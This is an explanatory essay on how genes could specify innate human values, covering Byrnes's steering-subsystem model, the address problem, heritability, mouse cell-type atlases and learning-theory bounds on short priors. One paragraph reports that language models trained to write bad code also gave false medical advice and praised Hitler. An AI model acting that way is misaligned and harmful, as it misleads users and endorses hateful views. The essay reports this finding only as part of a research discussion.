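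An assessor that has learned to recognise its owner's stress now responds to Zoe's. The steering subsystem receives this prediction together with a signal that a person is in mind, so it can treat the stress as somebody else's. Byrnes adds a setting for whether that person is a friend or an enemy, which makes a friend's pleasure feel good and an enemy's feel bad. He leaves most of the task of telling friends from enemies to other instincts, so a large part of the problem remains unsolved.

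The same circuit could also make people want others to like them. Eye contact activates it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. If they seem pleased at that moment, they are probably pleased with you. Over time, your brain would learn to seek situations in which other people feel good about you. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls this Approval Reward and distinguishes it from Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant even when it has nothing to do with you.

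He also distinguishes innate drives from desires. A drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem and may not match any familiar concept. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. On this view, Marblestone wants LeCun's approval because he has an innate drive that responds to signs of other people's feelings, and years of experience have attached it to the opinions of scientists. He was not born wanting LeCun's approval, or even status as such.

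The model implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. The hypothalamus has no concept of a saxophone, so it can't respond directly to the fact that Zoe is looking at one. It has signals for pain, arousal and pleasure, so it can use a prediction that she feels one of these. Byrnes thinks this fits everyday experience. He is very confident about the inborn detectors and the assessors, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best".

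### Hands, parents and hunger

Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that also uses a crude inborn cue to label a richer concept. It explains how infants could learn about hands and gaze. The model starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so these events give the system examples of what hands look like. An inborn face detector then draws attention to the eyes. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the position of the hand helps to teach the system which way the eyes are pointing. Following another person's gaze can help a child learn by imitation.

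This model shows that a simple cue can lead to one concept, which then helps in learning another. Genes would need to specify the detector for moved objects, the face detector and the order of learning, but not where the concept of gaze will form. The model deals with perception, so it doesn't explain why a child would care about hands.

Jacob Cannell proposed a general version of this idea, which he calls proxy matching. Genes build a simple circuit whose activity coincides, during some period of development, with that of the learned circuit for the desired concept. The brain uses this overlap to find the learned circuit, which gradually takes over from the simple one. His main example is filial imprinting. A chick's inborn circuit detects something like a large moving thing that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. Once the chick has learned what its parents look like, it follows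 only them. If the large moving thing during the sensitive period is a human or a glider, the chick can become attached to that instead.

Such mistakes are good evidence that the inborn cue is crude. In another that Cannell cites, close relatives who grew up apart can be attracted to each other, although people rarely feel attracted to those they grew up with. The brain seems to use childhood familiarity as a stand-in for kinship. Cannell thinks jealousy depends first on attraction to single out a particular person, and then on cues such as smiles, laughter and eye contact to detect that person's interest in someone else.

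Turner wasn't persuaded that this solves the address problem. He replied that imprinting relies on things a chick can see, so genes never had an obstacle to overcome. He also couldn't think of a cue that would explain why people care so consistently about punishing cheats. Another commenter suggested that genes could pick out family by storing the face a child sees most often, or by using smell. Turner accepted that this could work but doubted it would locate the learned concept of family.

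Part of this dispute is about what counts as access. Turner and Cannell agree that genes can build simple detectors and that learning can extend their effects. They disagree about how many human values have a cue good enough to start the process. Parents and spiders have plausible cues, but nobody in the discussion proposed one for sunk costs, which are also on Turner's list. Turner and Pope expect such biases to come from how people learn rather than from a dedicated circuit.

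Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner looked for the connection in the wrong place. Long before animals had a cortex, they had systems that regulated hunger, directed them to mates and kept them out of danger. According to Kulveit, evolution only had to connect the cortex to signals from these older systems, not specify their goals again. The signals reach the cortex through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Genes can then fix a target such as "not hungry", and the cortex learns which objects and actions help to reach it.

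The cortex develops much of its model of the world while learning to predict these signals, so its important concepts are connected to the body from the start. As evidence, Kulveit notes that merely thinking about a threatening person with a weapon produces bodily signs of fear. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement for bodily regulation, in which the brain models the body's condition and tries to meet the body's needs before they arise.

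Turner granted that he should have discussed these older systems, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. The imagined weapon doesn't show that they do, because an assessor that had learned to predict fear would produce the same reaction. Kulveit's proposal is strongest for values tied to an obvious bodily state, such as hunger or lust, but Turner couldn't see how it made love for one's family any easier to explain.

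### Does heritability refute the argument?

Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner and Pope had misunderstood how evolution works. Genes build slightly different spines and retinas, and selection keeps those that work, so genes don't have to examine a finished one and copy its design back into DNA. This is true, but it doesn't answer Turner, because development puts the parts of a spine in predictable places, while a circuit for fear of death would have to connect to something that forms during life.

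Miller's evidence from heritability needs a fuller answer. Heritability is the share of the differences in a population that genetic differences account for:

$$h^2=\frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

Heritability is the share of the total variation in a trait that is due to genes. Miller pointed out that human values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. He argued that Turner and Pope's theory predicts the opposite trend, because in their theory, genes set up a simple reward system before birth and experience shapes the rest.

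Byrnes accepts the findings but not this prediction. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose inborn reward circuitry would make authoritarian ideas appealing. She never comes across them in her sheltered childhood, but is drawn to them as an adult, when she meets more people and reads more widely. Genetic differences can therefore have larger effects as people gain freedom to find what suits them. For example, if V_G rises from 20 to 50 while V_P stays at 100, heritability rises from 20 to 50 per cent, even though no gene refers to a political doctrine. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward circuitry would have this effect on Alice.

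The reward circuitry also changes with age, so genes continue to affect it after birth. Sex drive, for example, increases at puberty. Miller also cited brain scans showing genetic influence throughout the cortex. Byrnes replied that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, and that only the fine detail starts out random. Similarly, the designers of an image-recognition network decide which layers connect before training sets the weights.

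In this way, inborn reward circuitry could produce desires that take far longer to describe than the circuitry itself. Byrnes likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River in Boston, his neighbour and thousands of other things. Nobody supposes that he has a separate gene for liking each one. Genes that affect taste help explain why he likes chocolate, and others may affect his sense of beauty and so how much he likes the river. A first kiss on the riverbank would have made him like it a little more.

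Heritability can't show whether Miller or Turner is right, because it measures how much genes matter, not how they act. Pope guesses that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. One commenter suggested a better test: looking for a genetic change that affects a single concept, such as how people think about power, and has no other effect on behaviour. Finding one would show that DNA can influence a single concept, even if indirectly. But it would be hard to establish that the change had no other effects.

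Miller also raised a difficulty for any theory that relies heavily on learning. If experience could easily change what people find rewarding, others would exploit this, so he expects evolution to have protected the reward system. Byrnes's model includes some protection, since the steering subsystem can overrule an assessor. But the assessors must also be flexible enough to learn about podcasts, which leaves some room for manipulation.

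### What have neuroscientists tested?

Counts of cell types support the division into learning and steering subsystems. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review atlases of the mouse brain that identified thousands of types of neuron. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons. They suggest that the cortex and cerebellum repeat a few learning circuits many times, while the deep regions contain a large collection of special-purpose circuits. The pattern fits Byrnes's theory, but Chen and Macosko proposed this explanation after the atlases had appeared, and the counts don't show whether assessors exist.

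Experiments also link particular drives to particular cells. According to Chen and Macosko, stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory has found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. These results support the idea of hardwired drives, which few people in this debate dispute.

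The evidence for learned predictors comes mainly from flies and birds. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its main centre for associative learning. Dopamine often acts as a teaching signal, so each compartment could be learning to predict something different. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird has memorised from its tutor. These responses largely disappear when the bird sings to a potential mate. A reward signal can therefore depend on something the animal has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires, though a remembered song is much simpler than the thought that a colleague has lost respect for you.

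Nobody has yet found the circuits that Byrnes proposes for compassion or the desire for approval, and he still describes the theory as a sketch in the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that almost nobody working between neuroscience and AI studies the brain's reward function. As one experiment, he suggests finding an inborn face detector in an animal's brainstem, tracing the cells it connects to, and testing whether any of them signal the presence of another member of the species. The result would be hard to check in humans because, as the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre notes, the hypothalamus is too small to show up readily on functional MRI.

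## Are innate values a few simple drives or a long list of special cases?

The genome is too small to list a brain's connections, but it has plenty of room for a long list of drives. In a *Book review* of *The Heart of the Brain*, by the neuroscientist Gareth Leng, Byrnes gives his guess of a few thousand lines of pseudocode for the human hypothalamus. He has little confidence in the figure, but thinks it is "certainly not millions". If the description takes 5,000 lines of 40 bytes each, its share of the genome's capacity is

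$$\frac{5{,}000\times 40\ \text{bytes}}{750\ \text{million bytes}}\approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03 per cent. Those 200 kilobytes are also less than 0.3 per cent of the DNA under detectable selection. Even a million lines would take up only about 5 per cent of the genome. The slowness of selection could be a tighter limit. If Worden's guess of 1.25 megabytes for all brain design is right, 5,000 lines would use up 16 per cent of it, and a million lines would be impossible.

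Pseudocode can make a drive look shorter than it is. A line such as "if a spider approaches, flinch" works only if some other circuit can detect a spider. Marblestone told Patel that genes also have to build the steering subsystem's own vision, hearing and touch. Patel asked how much DNA all this takes, and Marblestone didn't know.

### Short descriptions and few dimensions

The list of the brain's connections is about two billion times longer than 200 kilobytes, so innate values are probably short compared with the brain. They may still have many dimensions, because the length of a description doesn't determine how many dimensions it covers. A single dimension can need a long description. The one-sentence rule "keep each of a thousand chemicals in the blood at its present level" sets a thousand independent goals.

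*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that the few channels it proposes for motivation let small genetic changes alter behaviour locally. The post then considers how much of a person's behaviour an observer would have to watch to work out what that person wants. It uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

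Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features of the world that the person might care about, ε is the error the observer will tolerate, δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding that error, and γ sets how far ahead the person looks. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps), ten features require about 120 million demonstrations and a thousand require 21 billion. The post concludes that nobody could learn values with a thousand dimensions.

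However, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and an observer might need far fewer, so it can't show that complex values are unlearnable. Even if they were unlearnable, human values might not be simple, since evolution had no reason to make them easy for an observer to learn. The post refers to the channels in Byrnes's model, but Byrnes suggests there are hundreds or thousands of these, far more than ten.

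A commenter on the post offered evidence from language models. Training a model to write bad code can also lead it to give false medical advice and express support for Hitler, and one or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change. Another commenter replied that such a direction relies on a concept of goodness the model has already learned. A model probably has a direction for elephants too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The supporter of low-dimensional values accepted this and suggested measuring what fraction of a model's weights deal with goodness. That would measure the size of a learned concept, so it wouldn't show how much information genes have to supply.

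### The case for a few simple drives

Turner infers from the address problem that the hardwired machinery behind human values is relatively simple. He thinks it mainly sets up the brain's broad learning systems and adjusts how each region learns. Cannell has a similar view of the brain as a universal learning machine. He proposes that people learn all their important mental algorithms, and that genes supply only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits.

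In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and that they affect behaviour partly through their associations with low-level reward signals. The content of a value such as justice would then come mostly from what people say about it. One reader of Byrnes's review gave sport as an everyday example. The reader used to wonder how genes could encode an interest in a particular sport, and now suspects that a sport might appeal because it involves fast-moving objects and the smell of grass.

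These arguments limit what an inborn drive can refer to, but not how many drives there are. A genome could specify a thousand crude detectors, each connected to its own reaction, without having to refer to a learned concept. Cannell himself accepts that the reward machinery is somewhat complicated.

### The case for a long list

A very simple reward can be enough for a learner that gets unlimited practice. The chess program AlphaZero learned its strategies from a reward of +1 for a win and –1 for a loss. Chen and Macosko argue that animals need a more complex reward function because they can fail in many ways and don't get a second chance. An animal whose only reward was survival would die before it could learn from losing that reward.

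Marblestone thinks evolution used many intermediate rewards. AI researchers usually train a network with a simple loss function, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. He told Patel that evolution may have built much more complexity into the brain's loss functions, with different ones for different areas, switching on at different ages. In Asterisk he suggests that beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks. His most developed example, taken from Byrnes, is a proposed inborn rule to laugh at mild signs of danger, such as tickling, when nothing else suggests serious trouble.

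Chen and Macosko borrow Byrnes's comparison of innate values to the "business logic" in a company's software. The cortex can save space by finding patterns in the world, but a programmer has to write out arbitrary rules and exceptions one at a time. Leng's book describes one such rule. After a rat eats, its brain releases a molecule that makes certain neurons release oxytocin, which promotes friendliness and sex. This is useful because a hungry rat should look for food first. But the rule doesn't hold during pregnancy, and in humans eating releases vasopressin instead. It would be hard to derive these details from any general principle.

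Some of these rules seem to have their own cells. Besides the cell groups for thirst, itching, nausea and isolation, Chen and Macosko cite one for air hunger, the urge to breathe. They also cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. These cases don't show that generosity has its own circuit, because they involve only a few patients and a current affects many cells at once.

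Dulac's laboratory has studied social need more precisely, identifying the hypothalamic neurons involved. Mice find isolation unpleasant and interact more when they next have company. David Anderson's laboratory found a circuit with different hypothalamic neurons that controls mating by combining an animal's drive state with social contact. Social motivation therefore seems to consist of several drives. However, the need for company works much like hunger, building up with deprivation and easing when the animal finds company. If evolution reused one design for many needs, a long list of drives could still have a fairly short description.

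### Counting cell types

Marblestone told Patel that specialised drives probably need specialised cells, because neurons that have to find different targets without learning need different surface molecules, which makes them different types. The cortex can repeat the same few types because learning determines the rest of the wiring.

Two atlases of the mouse brain from 2023 made it possible to check this. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) measured which genes were active in about 4 million individual cells and grouped similar cells by computer. They found 5,322 types, of which 5,205 were neurons. Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely. Some types count towards two of the groups in this table.

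| Group of neurons | Types found by Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Cortex and hippocampus, excitatory | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and pallidum, inhibitory | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and nearby parts of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Thalamus and its neighbour the habenula, excitatory | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, excitatory, dopamine and serotonin | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 1,040 |

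*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) used a different method and found 4,998 cell types. The midbrain had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the hindbrain.

Chen and Macosko, who both worked on the second atlas, compared the number of types in each region with its number of neurons. They describe the relationship as a power law:

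$$T = a\,N^{b}$$

where T is the number of types, N is the number of neurons and a is a constant. In the learning subsystem, b is below 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons. In the steering subsystem it is above 1, so they increase faster. Chen and Macosko's text doesn't give values for b, but 0.2 and 1.2 can serve as an illustration. A region with ten times as many neurons would then have 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and 16 times as many in the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko think this explains how the human cortex could double in size compared with the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, since growth mostly required more copies of existing types.

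The difference in variety is large, but the exponents are less certain. *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* (Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues, 2018) calculated the neuron counts from stained brain tissue. Earlier counts covered only about 4 per cent of regions and often disagreed by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size can't hide the contrast between the cortex and the hypothalamus, but it could easily change the slope among a few brainstem regions. The comparison also covers regions within one species, so it doesn't show that a brainstem gains cell types as it evolves to be larger.

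### Does each type of cell stand for a value?

Many of the deep types probably have little to do with values. Swallowing, for example, needs a brainstem circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing. Chen and Macosko say the steering subsystem runs hundreds of such patterns. Byrnes suspects that the brainstem specialises more in movements and early sensory processing, and the hypothalamus more in high-level control. If so, most of the midbrain and hindbrain types in the table shouldn't count as drives.

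The cell types also reflect how the brain develops. Yao and colleagues found that similar types tend to lie close together or share an origin in the embryo. The genes that best distinguish the types encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off and help lay out the regions of the brain. Two types might therefore differ because they formed in different places, even if they do similar jobs. Types in the deep regions are more alike than those in the cortex. The deep regions have so many types partly because they contain many small clusters of neurons, though many of the clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem each contain fewer types than a single area of cortex.

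Yao and colleagues also think the deep regions are ancient and have changed little because survival depends on them, while the upper regions, including the cortex, have expanded and diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think instead that selection keeps favouring new cell types in the deep regions. Finding out which view is right would require comparing species.

Any count of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* divides the same cells into 4, 13, 52, 156 or 452 groups. Langlieb and colleagues say some of their types may be temporary states that change with an animal's experience. But Yao and colleagues probably missed some midbrain and hindbrain types, because large neurons often die when researchers separate the cells.

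Even a perfect count of types wouldn't be a count of bits. Thirteen on-off switches have 8,192 possible settings, enough to give every type in either atlas its own label. Most of the information would be in what each type connects to and how it responds. A table with one bit for every ordered pair of the 1,404 types in the hypothalamic group, recording whether the first connects to the second, would take

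$$1{,}404^2\approx 2\ \text{million bits}$$

or about 250 kilobytes. The same table for all 5,205 types of neuron would take 3.4 megabytes, less than half a per cent of the human genome's capacity. The smaller figure is close to the 200 kilobytes of pseudocode, though this is probably a coincidence, since one describes connections in a mouse and the other describes rules in a human. Neither includes everything a drive needs, and both might shrink if many drives share a design. Still, they suggest that innate values need somewhere between a few hundred kilobytes and a few megabytes.

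### What would settle it?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a way to test how many dimensions human values have. Researchers would ask people to choose between pairs of options and see how many answers it takes before predictions of their other choices stop improving much. If values have about ten dimensions, this should take roughly 150 answers. But adults' choices also reflect a lifetime of learning, so the test can't show how many drives they were born with.

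Experiments on mice could come closer to answering this question. Researchers could silence one type of cell at a time and measure how hard the animals work for each of a few hundred things, such as salt, warmth or the company of a sibling. The results would form a table with a row for each cell type and a column for each thing. The rank of this table is the smallest number of patterns that can be combined to produce every row. A rank of about ten would mean that the drives are low-dimensional, while a rank in the hundreds would favour the long list. The researchers would have to separate motivation from ability, because a mouse that can't swallow will stop eating even if it is hungry.

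A high rank would not determine the description length, since many drives could share one design. Marblestone suggests finding the genes that distinguish the steering subsystem's cell types and guide their wiring, then adding up how much DNA they occupy. Many of these genes probably have other functions elsewhere in the body, so the total would overstate how much of the genome is needed to specify values.

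## Why would a short prior generalise better than a detailed one?

A few hundred kilobytes of innate values is short compared with a list of the brain's connections, but that alone is no reason to expect the values to work in new conditions. Zador takes his reason from statistics. He suggests that a small genome affects the bias-variance trade-off, "shifting the balance from variance to bias". Imagine fitting the same kind of rule many times, each time to a different sample of past cases. Bias is the error that remains in the average of the fitted rules. Variance measures how far individual rules scatter around that average because of accidents in their samples. For squared errors,

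$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

where noise is the part that no rule could predict.

Suppose a rodent species lives in 100 valleys and has to store fat before winter. The ideal amount differs between valleys with a variance of 1, and the weather makes the amount needed in any one winter vary with a variance of 9. A short rule sets one amount for all the valleys. Its squared bias averages 1, and its variance is close to zero because it is fitted to winters from every valley. A longer rule sets a separate amount for each valley, which removes the bias but gives a variance of 9 divided by the number of winters. That variance is 2.25 after four winters, so the short rule is better, but it falls to 0.25 after 36 winters, when the longer rule is better. The two rules are equally accurate after about nine winters, so the best amount of detail depends on how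 much experience is available to fit the rule.

### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the maxim that people should prefer simpler explanations, other things being equal. Learning theory can partly justify it by counting the possible rules. A rule that gives the wrong response in 10 per cent of cases has a 0.9^1000 chance, or about 2 × 10^-46, of getting 1,000 independent cases right. There are about 10^30 rules of 100 bits, so even if every one were this bad, the chance that any would have a perfect record is only about 2 × 10^-16. A 100-bit rule with a perfect record is therefore almost certainly wrong in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. But there are about 10^1505 rules of 5,000 bits, enough for a great many bad ones to have perfect records by luck, so a perfect record is weaker evidence that a rule of this length is good. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011)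 uses this kind of argument to explain why the razor works.

Most useful rules make some mistakes, and the Occam bound allows for this. Let L be the length of a rule in bits, m the number of independent cases, and d the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule satisfies

$$\text{true error}\le\text{observed error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/d)}{2m}}$$

The proof starts with one rule chosen in advance. The chance that its observed error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2mε²). The total risk d is then divided among all possible rules, with each rule of L bits getting a share of d × 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most d, as long as no rule's code is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the square root. A longer rule gets a smaller share of the risk, so it needs a wider margin.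 *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) notes that such a bound does not assume any relationship between the preference for certain rules and the process that produces the cases.

With d at 0.05, the added term is:

| Length of rule | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 1,024 bits | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 5,000 bits | 0.42 | 0.042 |

A full table of responses to ten yes-or-no cues takes 1,024 bits, and each additional cue doubles the size. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) finds the same doubling for decision trees, which work through a series of yes-or-no questions.

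A short rule can also be wrong. Suppose a 100-bit rule has an observed error of 0.30 and a 5,000-bit rule has one of 0.02. With 10,000 cases, the bound guarantees that the short rule's true error is at most 0.36 and the long rule's at most 0.44. With a million cases, these limits fall to 0.31 and 0.06. Someone choosing the rule with the lower limit would therefore pick the short one with 10,000 cases and the long one with a million.

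### What counts towards the length

Another way to choose is the minimum description length principle, under which the best rule is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the rule and a list of its exceptions. Suppose a 50-bit rule for recognising safe berries is wrong about 5 of 1,000 berries. Identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, so the total is 100 bits, which is shorter than a 200-bit rule with no exceptions. With 10,000 berries and the same error rate, the short rule's total rises to about 700 bits, so the 200-bit rule is better.

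*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) connects this principle to the Occam bound, because both give each rule a guarantee that depends on its length. But the two can lead to different choices. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* shows that choosing by description length can go wrong if none of the available models is correct, while choosing the rule with the lowest Occam bound still leads towards the best available one. This difference matters for animals because inborn rules never describe the world exactly.

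PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to cases where many rules would do equally well. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They replace L ln 2 with

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

Here P assigns a probability to each rule h before any cases arrive, and Q does so afterwards. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) explains that an efficient code based on P uses log₂(1/P(h)) bits for rule h. If Q gives all its probability to one rule, D is the length of that rule's code in bits, multiplied by ln 2.

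The same formula applies to wiring that development leaves to chance. Suppose a neuron can connect to any of 8,000 cells, and 1,000 of them are of the right type. Specifying one particular cell takes 13 bits, but if any cell of the right type will do, D is only 3 bits. The other 10 bits don't make the animal more likely to overfit.

Zador also suggests that the genome may act as an information bottleneck, a term from a method that compresses observations instead of rules. The aim is to find a summary T of an input X that keeps what is useful for predicting Y, by minimising

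$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)$$

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and β sets how much prediction is worth. A chick that attends only to whether something moves like an animal has kept very little of the scene. But a short rule doesn't have to discard detail. "Copy the input" is very short and keeps everything, while a table of arbitrary yes-or-no responses to a million scenes is long and reduces each scene to one bit.

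The link between compressing inputs and generalising is also disputed. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a bottleneck necessary for generalisation in one prediction task. They also list the main objections, including that networks can generalise without compressing their inputs and that too much compression can make what a network has learned less transferable.

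### Priors that overfit past environments

Under the Occam bound, a value prior of 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits, needs about 55 million independent cases to reduce the added term to 0.1. Evolution seems to have had far more, since according to Zador it has worked on "countless quadrillions of individuals". If each life were an independent case, 10^15 lives would reduce the term to about 0.001 even for a rule as long as the whole human genome. Overfitting would then hardly be a danger, and limiting the genome's size would bring little benefit.

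But lives aren't independent. A thousand rodents that live through the same mild winter provide plenty of evidence about that winter but very little about winters in general. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) gives a theory for this situation. A learner faces many related tasks, drawn at random from a fixed source, and has to find a bias that will help with future tasks from that source. In one experiment Baxter describes, a program used 400 Japanese characters to learn how to measure the similarity of handwritten characters, then used this measure to learn 2,600 others.

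Baxter shows that when networks share learned features across tasks, the number of examples needed per task scales roughly as a + b/n. Here n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples needed if the right features are already known, and b reflects how many sets of features are possible. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, a single task needs about 10,100 examples, while each of 100 tasks needs about 200. Similarly, an animal whose ancestors lived in many environments could inherit a prior that leaves it much less to learn.

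Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, proved a bound for priors learned in this way. In simplified notation, with probability at least 1 − d,

$$\text{error on new tasks}\le\text{observed error}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{G+K_i+\ln(2nm_i/d)}{2(m_i-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{G+\ln(2n/d)}{2(n-1)}}$$

The terms correspond roughly to these parts of evolution:

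| Term | In machine learning | In evolution |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of tasks | Number of separate environments a lineage has lived in |
| mᵢ | Number of cases in task i | Experiences during lifetimes in environment i |
| G | Information in the learned prior | Information that selection has put into the genome |
| Kᵢ | Extra information learned in task i | What an animal learns beyond its innate prior |

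G compares the result of learning with a starting point fixed in advance, much as Hledík and colleagues measured genetic information by comparing evolution under selection with chance. The last square root matters most for the genomic bottleneck. In *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024) explain for a similar bound that this term can shrink only with more tasks, not with more cases from the same tasks.

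For a prior of 100 bits and 1,000 environments, the last term is 0.2. For a prior of 200 kilobytes, the term falls to 0.1 only with about 55 million environments. Worden put the number of generations since the first brains at perhaps 100 million, but successive generations usually live in much the same conditions, so the number of independent environments must be far smaller. With a million independent environments, the term for the 200-kilobyte prior is about 0.74, which makes the guarantee nearly useless because error can't exceed 1. The bound covers the worst case and real priors may do much better, so this doesn't show that animals have overfitted. It does show how innate values could overfit even after quadrillions of lives, because those lives shared far fewer independent environments.

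Artificial learners do overfit in this way. Amit and Meir created tasks from images of handwritten digits by shuffling which label went with which digit. Without a learned prior, a network that learned a new shuffling from 2,000 images had an error rate of 2.27 per cent. A prior learned from only one or two earlier shufflings made the network worse, but a prior from three or more helped, and one from five cut the error rate to 0.75 per cent. In another set of tasks, made by swapping pixels, a useful prior took more tasks to learn when the tasks differed more. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) consistently found overfitting when a learner practised on 200 mathematical functions, and none when the supply of functions was unlimited.

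*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes a related failure. A network that is supposed to work out each object's orientation from a few examples can instead memorise the standard pose of every object it trains on. It then does well on new pictures of those objects but can't use the examples it is given for a new object. An animal with a separate fixed instinct for each ancestral environment would have the same weakness in a new environment.

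Sharing a prior also helps only if the environments have something in common. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) points out that learning a shared prior adds one complexity term to the bound, which is worth it if the prior makes each task easier. Even when the average error is low, some tasks can go badly. Baxter notes that if the average error on new tasks is 0.05, as many as a tenth of them could still have an error of 0.5 or more.

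### How selection penalises detail

Natural selection doesn't calculate any of these bounds, so something else has to make unnecessary detail costly. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, argue that selection does this by itself. In a standard model of evolution, the share x of genetic type i changes in proportion to its fitness f:

$$x_i^{(t+1)}\propto x_i^{(t)}f_i^{(t)}$$

Bayes' rule for updating beliefs has the same form. The probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. A type's share of the population therefore corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence.

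Suppose half a population has one simple rule with a fitness of 0.9. The other half is divided equally among 1,024 versions of a detailed rule with ten on-off settings. One version suits the present environment perfectly and has a fitness of 1, while the rest die out quickly. The best version starts with 1/1,024 as many carriers as the simple rule, so it takes

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}024}{\ln(1/0.9)}\approx 66\ \text{generations}$$

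to catch up. Each extra setting halves its starting share and adds about 6.6 generations. If the environment changes every 50 generations, and a different version is best each time, the simple rule stays ahead.

Rappeport and Nitzan call the disadvantage of excessive detail "overfitness". In their simulations, selection tended to favour types about as complex as their environment, and frequent changes favoured simpler types. Their model leaves out mutation and assumes all the variants exist at the start. Still, it shows how selection could favour short rules even in a genome with plenty of free space.

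### Environments of a new kind

All the bounds assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Baxter's version allows new tasks, but only from the same source. None of the bounds applies to a novel environment, and David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows why mathematics alone can't provide a guarantee there. Suppose an animal may meet ten situations, each with one correct response out of two, and its ancestors have met eight of them. There are four possible combinations of correct responses to the other two. Averaged over these four combinations, every rule that fits the first eight situations gets one of the two new ones right, regardless of its length. A short rule has an advantage only if simple patterns in old situations tend to hold in new ones.

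In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a learner that penalises complexity will find the true rule under two assumptions. The first is that the correct response to each input stays the same in new conditions, even though some inputs become more or less common. The second is that the true rule is the simplest, by a measure chosen beforehand, of all the rules that fit the old cases equally well. If the true rule is simpler than its rivals by a clear margin, the learner's error in the new conditions falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

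They illustrate this with a small network that learned to copy its input, three numbers close to 0 or 1. It was trained on four of the eight combinations and could then copy the other four. The researchers also trained networks to copy the first four combinations but give wrong answers on the rest. These networks did equally well on the first four but had larger weights, which the researchers used as the measure of complexity. The example shows that preferring simpler networks can pick out the right rule, but the researchers had chosen a simple rule as the right one.

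Innate values can violate either assumption. A taste for sweetness is a simple guide to good food where sugar is scarce. If sugar becomes plentiful, an animal can still detect sweetness just as well, but eating as much as possible is no longer the best response.

### Short in which language?

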